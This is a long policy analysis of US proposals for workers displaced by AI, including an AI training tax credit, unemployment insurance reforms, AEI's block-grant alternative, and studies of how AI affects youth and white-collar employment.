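Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the AI Workforce Training Act on 13 February 2026. It would let an employer subtract 30 percent of its AI training costs from its tax bill, up to $2,500 a year for each employee trained. An employer would reach that limit by spending about $8,333 a year on an employee. The limit would rise with inflation from 2027.

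The U.S. House's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) covers three kinds of cost:

- fees for accredited AI programmes, including courses on data literacy, machine learning or writing prompts
- employees' wages while they attend
- the cost of developing or providing training in-house

Because wages count toward the credit, an employer would get more for training well-paid staff. The table shows the credit for a 40-hour course with a $2,000 fee.

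| Employee's hourly pay | Wages during the course | Total cost | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $800 | $2,800 | $840 |
| $40 | $1,600 | $3,600 | $1,080 |
| $100 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $1,800 |

A company's net gain would be somewhat smaller than the credit, because companies can already deduct training costs from their taxable profit and the bill would reduce that deduction by the amount of the credit. A company that claimed the full $2,500 would lose a deduction worth $525 at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. That would leave it $1,975 better off, about 24 percent of the $8,333 it had spent.

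The bill's wording may also let employers pool the credit limit across employees. It caps a company's total credit at $2,500 "for each employee" it trains, without clearly capping the amount for any one person. A company that spends $30,000 training an engineer and $100 on each of nine clerks would get $2,770 if the limit applies person by person, but $9,270 if it can pool all ten limits, with nearly all of the larger credit coming from the engineer's training. Congress could prevent this with a small change to the text.

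The sponsors argue that workers who can use AI will be more productive and keep up with a changing job market. In *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), Lawler says the credit would prepare people for "the high-paying tech jobs of tomorrow". Employers would choose the courses, so people would probably learn skills they could use at work straight away.

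This approach makes the most sense if AI mainly changes jobs rather than eliminating them. Palagashvili, the Mercatus Center economist, gave senators some evidence that it does. Among firms that reported effects on particular tasks, AI helped workers far more often than it took over their tasks.

But employers would also collect the credit for training they would have provided anyway. If a company already spent $1 million a year on AI courses and raised that to $1.2 million because of the credit, the Treasury would give up $360,000 in revenue for $200,000 of extra training.

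An employer also would not have to keep the people it trained. An insurer could teach ten claims handlers to use AI, claim up to $25,000, and then lay off two others because the ten could now do the work of twelve.

### Who would miss out on the credit

The bill gives companies a credit only for training their own employees, so it offers nothing to people who have already lost their jobs. A law firm that sends a paralegal on a $3,000 course can claim at least $900, but nobody gets a credit if the firm lays off the paralegal, who then pays for the same course. The paralegal could benefit only after finding a new employer willing to provide training.

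Graduates looking for a first job would miss out for the same reason, and so would freelancers and gig workers, who are not employees. These are many of the people unemployment insurance already excludes.

The credit would also do little for staff at charities, public schools and government agencies, because these employers generally pay no income tax. The credit can reduce a tax bill but cannot produce a refund, so a company that made a loss would usually have to save it for another year.

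The training must also be about AI. A claims handler who expected to lose their job might do better to study nursing, but their employer could not claim the credit for that course. The credit would therefore do more to help people stay in an occupation than to help them leave one.

Three government departments would advertise the credit and report to Congress each year on their campaign. The sponsors' announcement includes no cost estimate, but the government would lose $2.5 billion in tax revenue for every million employees for whom companies claimed the full amount.

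### What the Trump administration has done for workers

The administration has concentrated on skills and research. On its web page *AI Workforce Hub*, it promises to make "American workers and their families" the main beneficiaries of US leadership in AI. The hub is a Labor Department project to study how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, using public and private data. It also offers practical help, including a framework for teaching basic AI skills that the department released in February 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*.

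Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said in August 2025 that its first priority was "foundational AI literacy, which is not the entire answer". The Labor, Commerce and Education departments had recently published a joint plan called America's Talent Strategy. Nextgov's *Education and workforce training form core of national AI strategy* (2025) reported that the department was promoting AI literacy in all its education and training funds. According to FedScoop, Stockton also mentioned apprenticeships and rapid retraining, which he said should help workers "no matter where and how AI transforms" their industries.

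In April 2026 the Department of Labor (2026) agreed to work with the National Science Foundation on AI training and on research into how AI is changing the labor market. Their partnership supports a plan to spend up to $224 million on as many as 56 hubs in states and territories, according to Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative*. That would be $4 million per hub, or about $1 per worker in a state with four million workers. A hub could connect colleges with employers on that budget but could not retrain many people.

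In June, the Labor Department offered Rapid Reskill grants to fund career services and training for people who had already lost their jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* explains that the grants use an existing programme for dislocated workers. Grants from that programme have historically gone to areas with a mass layoff or similar event. If the new grants followed that pattern, they would miss people in offices that cut jobs one or two at a time.

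These grants have a clear advantage over every bill so far because the administration can make them without waiting for Congress. The PREPARE Act would only study a rapid retraining programme for workers displaced by AI, as Osmonbekov noted.

But none of these measures would increase or extend unemployment benefits. A laid-off office worker in Florida who took a free nine-month course would still run out of benefits after 12 weeks and need another way to pay the rent for the remaining six months. Michael Ryan, a personal finance writer quoted by Blake, said extra income during retraining could keep families from draining their retirement savings or taking a much worse job "out of desperation".

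Training also cannot help everyone if there are too few jobs. If ten people learn a new trade in a town with six openings, at least four will still need work. So Evermore is wary of enrolling huge numbers of people in long courses. She cites Molly Kinder's argument that the country has to create jobs people want and cannot rely on retraining workers for the jobs that exist.

### The case against a new entitlement

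Matt Weidinger of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, attacked Wyden's plans in the New York Post article *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* on 15 May 2026. He was responding to Wyden's earlier proposals, since Wyden released his draft bill five months later. He predicted that Wyden would use fear of AI to bring back Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the temporary programme that covered people outside regular unemployment insurance.

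The jobseeker allowance is the closest thing to it in the October draft. Weidinger's article does not cover transition wages or the higher benefits the bill would require states to pay.

#### Is a new programme needed?

Weidinger thinks Congress should be cautious because nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate and unemployment is low by historical standards. He adds that the federal government already spends $1.2 trillion a year on more than 90 programmes for people with low incomes.

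Supporters of larger benefits agree about the uncertainty but think it is a reason to prepare. The extended benefits in Wyden's bill depend on high unemployment, so they would cost little if AI destroyed few jobs. The higher regular benefits and the jobseeker allowance would cost money even in a good year, so Weidinger's call for caution applies more to them.

The $1.2 trillion is also less useful to displaced workers than it sounds, because much of it pays for programmes like Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. A laid-off accountant whose spouse earns $80,000 would probably qualify for little of this help, but could claim unemployment benefits. Equitable Growth notes that the 2025 budget act cut Medicaid and food aid, which leaves less support for anyone who loses a job.

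#### Would it invite fraud?

Weidinger's main objection is fraud. He cites a 36 percent improper-payment rate in the pandemic programme. He also quotes New Jersey's labor commissioner, who had to run the programme and told lawmakers in 2023, "Don't ever pass a program like PUA again."

Evermore blames the rush to pay people in 2020 and neglected state computer systems. Congress did not require claimants to prove they had been working, or states to check identities, until December 2020. A permanent programme could have these checks from the start.

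She also shows why not all improper payments are theft. Several states asked applicants only once whether they were out of work because of COVID-19. The Labor Department later decided that states needed an answer for every week, and anyone who did not reply counted as overpaid, even if they had never seen the question.

Some fraud risk would remain even in a well-run programme. When a warehouse worker claims regular benefits, the state can check the wage records the employer filed. It has no such records for a freelancer who worked for cash, or for someone who has never had a job. If the allowance were $250 a week, as in Wyden's earlier bill, a thief who got 1,000 false claims past the identity checks could collect $250,000 a week. Supporters need to explain how states would verify claims without wage records.

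They can fairly complain that both Congress and the administration have taken away money for fighting fraud. The American Rescue Plan of 2021 gave the Labor Department $2 billion for fraud prevention and for faster, fairer payment. According to Evermore, Congress halved this funding in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that states had already received. NELP's *May Jobs Report* puts the administration's cuts at hundreds of millions of dollars, some of which states were using to detect false claims.

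#### Would it add to the debt?

Weidinger warns that an open-ended entitlement "would only add to our already growing debt". Congress would set no yearly limit on spending, so the cost would depend on how many people claimed benefits.

The reply differs by benefit. Employers' state taxes would pay for higher regular benefits. The federal government would pay for extended benefits, but that spending should fall as the economy recovers. It is also hard to set a yearly limit on benefits that are supposed to grow in a recession. With a fixed budget, the government would have to cut payments or turn people away just when more people needed help.

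The jobseeker allowance is more vulnerable to Weidinger's criticism, because it would cost money every year and Wyden has not linked it to a particular tax. It would cost at most about $74 billion a year, or $740 billion over ten years. Supporters can answer that Republicans have accepted much more borrowing for other purposes, though that would not reduce the allowance's cost. Weidinger and Rachidi say in *Designing an Opportunity-Based Safety Net* that the 2025 budget act made the debt problem worse, and they cite an estimate that it will add $4.1 trillion to the debt through 2034.

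#### Would states become careless?

AEI also expects states to watch spending more closely when their own money is at risk. Weidinger wrote before the October draft, but this objection applies to the draft's plan for full federal funding of extended benefits. If Florida wrongly paid out $1 million in extended benefits, it would lose $500,000 of its own money today and nothing under the bill.

But a state can also save money by refusing honest claimants or setting very low benefit limits. Florida has a financial stake in its regular benefits, which are among the lowest in the country. Congress could separate the two incentives by paying for all correct benefits and charging states for a share of their mistakes. The 2025 budget act takes a similar approach to food stamps, where a state's costs will depend partly on its error rate.

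#### Would it discourage work?

Weidinger and his AEI colleague Angela Rachidi also worry that overlapping benefits can make extra work pointless. They cite analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, who studied a hypothetical single parent in Washington, DC, with a housing subsidy. The family would be no better off if the parent earned $65,000 a year instead of $11,000, because it would lose benefits as its income rose.

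Wyden's bill has a small version of this flaw in its rules for part-time work. Congress could fix it and keep the higher benefits by requiring states to reduce benefits by less than a dollar for each extra dollar a worker earns.

### One grant in place of 70 programmes

AEI's alternative is to merge about 70 small and medium-sized programmes for low-income people, which together spent $113.6 billion in fiscal year 2022, into one grant to the states. Each state would get a fixed share under a formula and could spend it on retraining, moving costs or whatever else its poorer residents needed. Federal law would set the goals, and states would have to show progress on employment, wages and poverty. Adults able to work would have to meet a work requirement.

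The grant has one clear advantage over aid that depends on the cause of a layoff. If several call centers closed, a state could help their workers retrain or move to another city without first establishing whether AI was responsible or waiting for Congress to create a new programme.

But the plan is mainly about poverty and would not change unemployment insurance, which Weidinger and Rachidi leave out of their spending totals because people qualify for it through past work, whatever their income. The Florida office worker would get no more in unemployment benefits and might not be poor enough to get help from the grant.

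Any money for displaced workers would also come from programmes that already serve poor families. If states spent 5 percent of the grant on retraining, they would have about $5.7 billion a year, enough for 570,000 people at $10,000 each, but they would have to spend that much less on other services.

A fixed grant would also buy less help per person in a slump. Take a state that reserves $100 million for displaced workers:

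| Displaced workers who need help | Amount per person |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | $5,000 |
| 40,000 | $2,500 |
| 80,000 | $1,250 |

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that works on policies for people with low incomes, made this objection to a similar plan from Paul Ryan, then a Republican congressman, in 2014. More than half the money for Ryan's grant would have come from food stamps, which expand automatically in a recession. The center also warned that states often use federal grants to replace their own spending. A state that received $50 million for retraining could cut its own training budget by the same amount, and workers would gain nothing.

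The AEI grant would not include food stamps, so the warning about recessions applies less to it. But Weidinger and Rachidi would separately make states pay up to half the cost of food stamps, disability payments and housing aid. States could reduce their share by getting more poor people into work. If AI caused a wave of layoffs, a state could miss its employment target and would then owe more just as its tax revenue fell.

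Past grants are not encouraging. Brookings' *Block grant mania* found that turning federal programmes into grants to states seemed to reduce funding and services, partly because Congress loses interest in spending it doesn't control. Weidinger and Rachidi admit that the grants Congress created in 1981 did not work as intended. They suggest states may have had too little to lose if their programmes failed, and want to hold states financially accountable for results this time.

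Congress has begun to consider a related idea, the Upward Mobility Act, which would let states redesign some of their aid programmes. Rachidi discussed it in the Sutherland Institute's *The US Needs a New Safety Net* (2026).

Palagashvili favours another state-led approach, in which states would adopt "portable" benefits so that people could keep their health insurance and retirement plans when they changed employers or became self-employed. She also told The New York Times, for *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*, that states should develop payments similar to unemployment benefits for contractors who cannot find work. She therefore agrees with Wyden that the present system leaves out too many people, but wants states to cover them.

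### Republican and business responses to Wyden's bill

Blake's report on the October draft quoted no Republican, administration official or business group. Their positions on unemployment insurance are clearer from their earlier actions.

Mike Crapo, the Idaho Republican who chairs the Finance Committee, once agreed with Wyden on a framework to reduce fraud and improve how states run unemployment insurance. It included standards for online claims, alternatives for people who needed to apply in person, and protection from unfair demands for repayment, according to NELP's *On the Bipartisan Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity and Improved Administration Framework*. NELP welcomed much of the framework but had concerns about parts of it.

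In April 2025 Wyden complained on the Senate floor that Republicans had abandoned a bipartisan proposal of this kind. The proposal would have given prosecutors more time to pursue pandemic fraud, made better use of data to prevent abuse, and helped states pay benefits on time in a crash (Congressional Record, 2025). The Oklahoma Republican he was arguing with had co-sponsored it. This suggests that Republicans object more to the size and reach of Wyden's benefits than to better administration, which his new draft largely omits.

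Large employers have focused on training. Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bank of America are among the main partners of RAISE US, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 with more than $500 million. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, founded it. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reported that the nonprofit would work with states and employers instead of the federal government, beginning in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah.

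The group is also exploring changes to corporate taxes and other incentives to keep people in work, which could go further than a credit for AI courses. The group's money would pay for $2,500 of training each for 200,000 people, about 3 percent of those now unemployed. Raimondo told Boak that unemployment could reach a level that "could destabilize our country and our democracy".

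## Is AI already costing jobs?

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States, but employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work it can do. Researchers disagree about how large this drop is and how much of it is due to AI. The dispute matters to Congress because layoff notices and regular unemployment benefits do little for people who were never hired.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

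The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of these firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could take over. Bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are fairly exposed, while construction workers are not.

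Across all ages, they found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group, it grew by about 4 percent.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The economists calculate that young people's employment in exposed occupations is now 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

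The 19 percent is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. The table applies the study's figures to 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25, about 570 of whom had exposed jobs in November 2022.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Less exposed jobs | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| All jobs | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The 507 exposed jobs are 19 percent fewer than 627, but total employment fell by only 20. Some young people who would once have joined a bank probably took less exposed work instead. Each of them widens the gap twice, by lowering the first row and raising the second. They have jobs, though they may be earning less than they hoped.

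Employers shrank these jobs by hiring less, not by dismissing young staff. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their employers, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly changed with exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to have Claude do tasks outright, and did not fall in the same way where they mostly use it to help with their work. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce that pattern.

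### What else changed after 2022

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and companies were starting to reverse their pandemic hiring sprees. Remote work may also have made employers less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations in a sample of firms going back to 2018. The table shows how much less young people's employment grew in the group most exposed to AI than in the least exposed.

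| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | Yes |
| Remote work | 15.2 | Yes |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | Barely |
| All three | 8.0 | No |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, though the measure of rate sensitivity mainly reflects goods-producing industries and may not fit office work well. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

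Adjusting for education shrinks the gap much more, but it is unclear whether this makes the estimate more accurate. If school closures left recent graduates less prepared for work, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI, and the smaller gap would be the better estimate. But if AI is especially good at what people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The economists treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as the ends of a range. They also found a gap among occupations with few graduates, so education probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

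Pandemic overhiring explains part of the fall. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level, which a return to normal can't explain.

A general hiring slowdown could still hurt these workers most, because people looking for their first job depend on new openings. The economists looked at occupations that don't require a degree, where people start work at more similar ages, and found a similar gap.

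A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, compared with 13.2 points less in the ADP data. The survey gap is within the margin of error. ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical US firms and have more AI-exposed jobs, so the 19 percent figure describes employers like these and could greatly overstate the national gap.

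The results from Brynjolfsson and colleagues make AI a plausible cause of some missing entry-level jobs, but do not show how many. The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI caused the decline.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US compared the current number of white-collar jobs among workers of all ages with the number expected if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 trend. Irwin and Brown reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that the trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, but there are only about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or about 4.5 percent.

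White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place". Employment can fall without layoffs if companies don't replace everyone who leaves.

The 1.5 million shortfall depends on how fast white-collar employment would have grown without AI. If that growth had been half a percentage point a year slower after 2019, the trend would reach only about 32.3 million jobs, and the shortfall would be about 400,000. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic overhiring may explain part of the gap.

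Their figures on job advertisements point more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. But the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so some of the decline could be a return to normal.

### Studies that find little effect on employment

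Two other researchers, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, detected no effect of AI on employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They identified the occupations with high use from records of what people ask Claude to do, then tested whether employment in those occupations changed after 2023 relative to the others.

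They did find a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the high-use occupations, which they estimate costs 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. The decline was largest for service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no significant effect on top earners. This conflicts with the ADP study, which found that employment changed but base pay mostly stayed the same. Wage growth in low-paid service jobs may also have slowed for reasons unrelated to AI.

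A March 2026 study by Anthropic found only a small, statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between workers exposed to AI and other workers, according to a summary by the technology consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The study also found that people aged 22 to 25 had become 14 percent less likely to find jobs in exposed occupations, but this result was only marginally significant.

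The table compares the four studies.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result for jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations | A 19% gap at ages 22–25, with no comparable gap among experienced workers |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | White-collar employment now and its 2005–2019 trend | 1.5 million missing jobs |
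| Edlich and Slok | Occupations with high and low AI use, before and after 2023 | No detectable effect |
| Anthropic | Workers exposed to AI and other workers | Little difference in unemployment, and possibly less hiring of the young |

### Why the studies disagree

Accounting for workers' ages resolves much of the disagreement. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a 19 percent shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 2 percent, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little difference when they combined all ages.

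The studies also define exposure differently. An occupation can score highly because AI could do its tasks, even if few employers use AI for them. Edlich and Slok instead count actual use, though only of one company's product, and classify 5.8 million workers as highly exposed. In the ADP study, the two most exposed groups included 57 percent of all workers aged 22 to 25. These definitions cannot fully explain why the studies' results differ, because the ADP results for young workers look much the same when the economists use Claude data instead.

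The choice of comparison also affects what each result means. The Burning Glass method captures everything that has held back office employment since 2019, including causes unrelated to AI. Comparing young workers in different occupations removes influences that affect all young people equally, such as a general recession. But a problem specific to office work can still look like an effect of AI, and a worker who moves between the two groups is counted twice, as a loss in one and a gain in the other.

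Based on these studies, AI has probably not reduced total employment by much so far, but low unemployment does not rule out that it has done harm.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The most widely quoted number is the Challenger, Gray & Christmas count of announced job cuts, which relies on the reasons employers give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 28 percent of these cuts to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026) and a third to market and economic conditions.

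Employers blamed AI for 71,825 job cuts from 2023 through 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). The firm began tracking AI as a reason for job cuts in 2023. Another 142,393 cuts blamed on AI this year bring the total to 214,218.

November's AI cuts were no longer mainly at technology companies. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, pointed to consumer-products makers and insurers that are planning long-term changes in how they work. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record.

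The count shows that more employers are willing to name AI, but it is a poor measure of how many jobs AI has eliminated:

- **It records plans.** Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Such a plan can enter the count years before the last worker leaves.
- **A few announcements can change it completely.** Employers blamed AI for only 142 cuts in December 2025, compared with about 21,000 in November 2026.
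- **It depends on what employers choose to say.** They have reasons to mention AI to investors and to leave it out of official forms, as New York's layoff notices suggest.
- **It misses jobs that disappear quietly.** An employer that stops hiring graduates has no job cuts to announce.

AI's share of announced job cuts, 21 percent so far this year, also looks larger because other cuts have fallen. Employers announced 41 percent fewer cuts overall than in the same months of 2025, and government accounted for more than half of that drop. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have made up 12 percent.

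Even if employers were right about every job cut they blamed on AI, the total would be small for an economy of this size. They attributed fewer cuts to AI in 11 months than there were new unemployment claims in the last week of November.

### What missing hires mean for Congress

Suppose an insurer normally hires 100 graduates a year and cuts this to 60 because AI can do much of the work. Over five years, it hires 200 fewer graduates. The insurer has no layoffs to report, and many of the graduates it would have hired may not qualify for regular unemployment benefits. Some will have found other work, perhaps at lower pay, and no programme will make up the difference.

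Higher and longer regular benefits would therefore do little about the harm the ADP study describes. The jobseeker allowance in Wyden's bill and the public jobs Kelly and Casar propose would address that harm better. Gene Sperling, a former White House adviser who supports Kelly's bill, argued in a November essay that full employment should come before cash payments. He wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown.

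Automatic triggers would also respond weakly. In the ADP sample, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 percent. This age group is less than a tenth of the workforce, so a similar fall nationwide would remove at most 0.2 percent of all jobs. Unemployment would rise by even less if some of these young people stayed in college or stopped looking for work, though they would still miss the start of a career.

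This evidence gives little support to the claim that regular benefits must rise because AI is already causing mass layoffs, but it doesn't weaken the case for preparing for layoffs later. Companies could hire fewer junior workers at first, then lay off experienced staff as AI improves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that college-educated workers exposed to AI are already facing more layoffs. If that pattern spread, regular benefits would matter much more.

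### What evidence would settle the dispute

Newer government survey data would help show whether the 19 percent gap in ADP's data comes from the choice of firms. If the American Community Survey for 2025 and 2026 showed a similar gap, that explanation would be much less likely. If the survey's gap stayed near 2 points, the 19 percent would look peculiar to large employers.

Comparing companies with and without AI, as Palagashvili proposes, would test AI's effect more directly. But the comparison could mislead, because struggling companies may adopt AI sooner and companies without it may freeze hiring if they expect to need fewer people soon. The best evidence would come from companies that gained access to AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

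If companies hired more young people for jobs exposed to AI while using more AI, interest rates and overhiring would look like better explanations than AI for the hiring slump. Office work shows early signs of a recovery. Job openings in finance and professional services jumped in October, as Irwin reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). Professional and business services accounted for about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs added that month, by the first estimate, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026).

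But job openings don't always lead to hires, and the overall hiring rate did not rise in October. In November the economy lost 6,000 jobs, and officials cut their estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. The October and November figures don't show what happened to people in their early twenties.

Some of the weakness could also come from a shortage of workers. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), thinks employers cannot add many jobs because most people who want to work already have one. Wages don't fit this explanation well. They rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, and employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to offer more.

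Economists at the Canadian bank RBC would look for evidence in productivity. They write in *Frozen job ladder* that it is too early to declare a lasting break caused by AI, and note that computers and the internet once raised productivity growth above 3 percent a year. Similar growth now would be good evidence that AI was changing production on a large scale, but it would not show who was losing work. Companies could also stop hiring junior staff in a few occupations without much effect on national productivity.

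### Forecasts of future job losses

In September 2026, Anthropic described three possible levels of disruption to the US job market. In the most severe scenario, which is not a prediction, AI could eliminate one in five white-collar jobs within four years (Jassem 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*).

Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimate that about 11 million US workers may have to change occupation over the next decade. The number could range from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers automate and how automation changes their demand for labor. They also think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. More than 70 percent of the decline in employment could be in the lowest-paid 40 percent of jobs, especially in office support, retail and transportation.

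Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since Anthropic sells AI and McKinsey advises businesses on using it. Their numbers measure different things. A worker who moves straight from a shrinking occupation to a growing one counts towards McKinsey's 11 million but may never claim unemployment benefits.

If Anthropic's severe scenario applied to the 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the Burning Glass figures, about 6.4 million would disappear. The effect on unemployment would depend on how many of those workers found other jobs within the four years. The table starts from today's 4.0 percent rate and assumes that those who didn't find jobs keep looking.

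| Share who have found other work | Additional unemployed people | National unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 1.6 million | about 4.9% |
| Half | 3.2 million | about 5.9% |
| None | 6.4 million | about 7.8% |

Even the rate in the last row is below the 8.5 percent at which Wyden's bill would reportedly provide its longest benefits. However, the triggers apply to each state separately, so a state with many office jobs could reach 8.5 percent while the national rate stayed well below it.

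## What longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance achieve

Unemployment benefits protect household spending but lengthen unemployment somewhat, though they seem to do so less in a recession. Evaluations of the main retraining programme for displaced workers conflict. The small wage insurance scheme attached to that programme got people back to work sooner. Nearly all this evidence comes from recessions, ordinary layoffs and import competition, so it is a weaker guide to what would happen if AI eliminated whole occupations.

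### Do higher benefits keep people out of work?

People on unemployment benefits may search less hard or hold out for a better job. Economists measure the combined effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which time out of work grows when benefits rise by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, a 10 percent rise in benefits would add 3 percent, or about four days, to a 20-week spell of unemployment.

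People on high benefits had better-paid jobs than people on low benefits and may differ in other ways, so researchers use quirks in the rules to isolate the effect of benefits. Suppose a state pays half of previous wages, up to $500 a week. Benefits then rise with past wages until those wages reach $1,000 a week, and stay flat above that. If benefits affect how long people stay unemployed, the relationship between past wages and time out of work should bend at $1,000. To study the effect of extra weeks of benefits, researchers can compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after a state changed the maximum number of weeks.

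Cohen and Ganong (2024), in *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance*, pooled 57 studies, most of which used natural experiments of this sort. The raw average elasticity was 0.43 for benefit size and 0.46 for the number of weeks. But statistically significant results were at least eight times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, so published studies exaggerate the effect. After correcting for this, Cohen and Ganong estimated that the elasticities for the average US worker were 0.34 for size and 0.23 for weeks.

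The effect grows as benefits become more generous. In a state like Florida, the corrected elasticities are 0.29 and 0.14, while in France they are 0.52 and 0.80.

The table uses these figures to estimate roughly how Wyden's standards would affect someone who would otherwise be out of work for 20 weeks. It takes each change separately. The last row assumes that the bill's 52 weeks are added to regular benefits, as in the 2025 version summarised by Senator Bennet's office in *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025).

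| Change | Elasticity | Increase in time out of work | Length of a 20-week spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's limit rises from 12 to 26 weeks | 0.14 | 11% | 22 weeks |
| Benefits rise from 50% to 75% of wages | 0.34 | 15% | 23 weeks |
| A Florida worker's benefit rises from $275 to $750 | 0.29 | 34% | 27 weeks |
| Total weeks in a severe slump rise from 39 to 78 | 0.23 | 17% | 23 weeks |

The third row is the most worrying for Wyden. Even a small elasticity can produce a large effect when the benefit nearly triples, and the true effect could be larger because the elasticity rises as benefits become more generous.

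Most of the extra spending would cover weeks when people would have been unemployed anyway, though. Someone in Florida who is out of work for 20 weeks currently gets 12 weeks of benefits. With a 26-week limit, this person would get 20 weeks without changing their behaviour, and perhaps another two if they searched less hard or waited for a better job.

Some research finds that benefits discourage work even less. Equitable Growth cites a study of California's administrative records from 2000 to 2020, which found that benefits did little to reduce work there.

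The jobseeker allowance could discourage some part-timers more. In the 2025 bill, it would have topped up anyone whose regular benefit was below $250 a week. Someone who had earned $200 a week and was looking for at least 20 hours of work would have received $150 in regular benefits and a $100 allowance, $50 more than the old job paid.

### What the money does for households

Unemployed people cut their spending sharply when their benefits run out. In *Consumer Spending during Unemployment*, Ganong and Noel (2019) used bank records to track households month by month. Spending fell by about 6 percent when people lost their jobs and by another 12 percent when their benefits stopped, even though they knew the date was coming. Equitable Growth describes similar research from the 2001 and 2007–2009 recessions, which showed that many recipients had not found work before their benefits ended, even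 after Congress added weeks of benefits. Their household incomes dropped dramatically unless they could move to other aid.

Benefits can also help people find better jobs. After North Carolina cut the size and duration of its benefits in 2013, workers took jobs that paid less and suited them less well. Other research cited by Equitable Growth found that benefits helped low-income workers get steadier, better-paid jobs than the ones they had lost. These gains partly make up for the longer time people spend searching.

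Economists have a standard formula for weighing the protection against the extra time out of work. In its simplest form, benefits are at the right level when:

risk aversion × fall in spending after job loss = elasticity of time out of work

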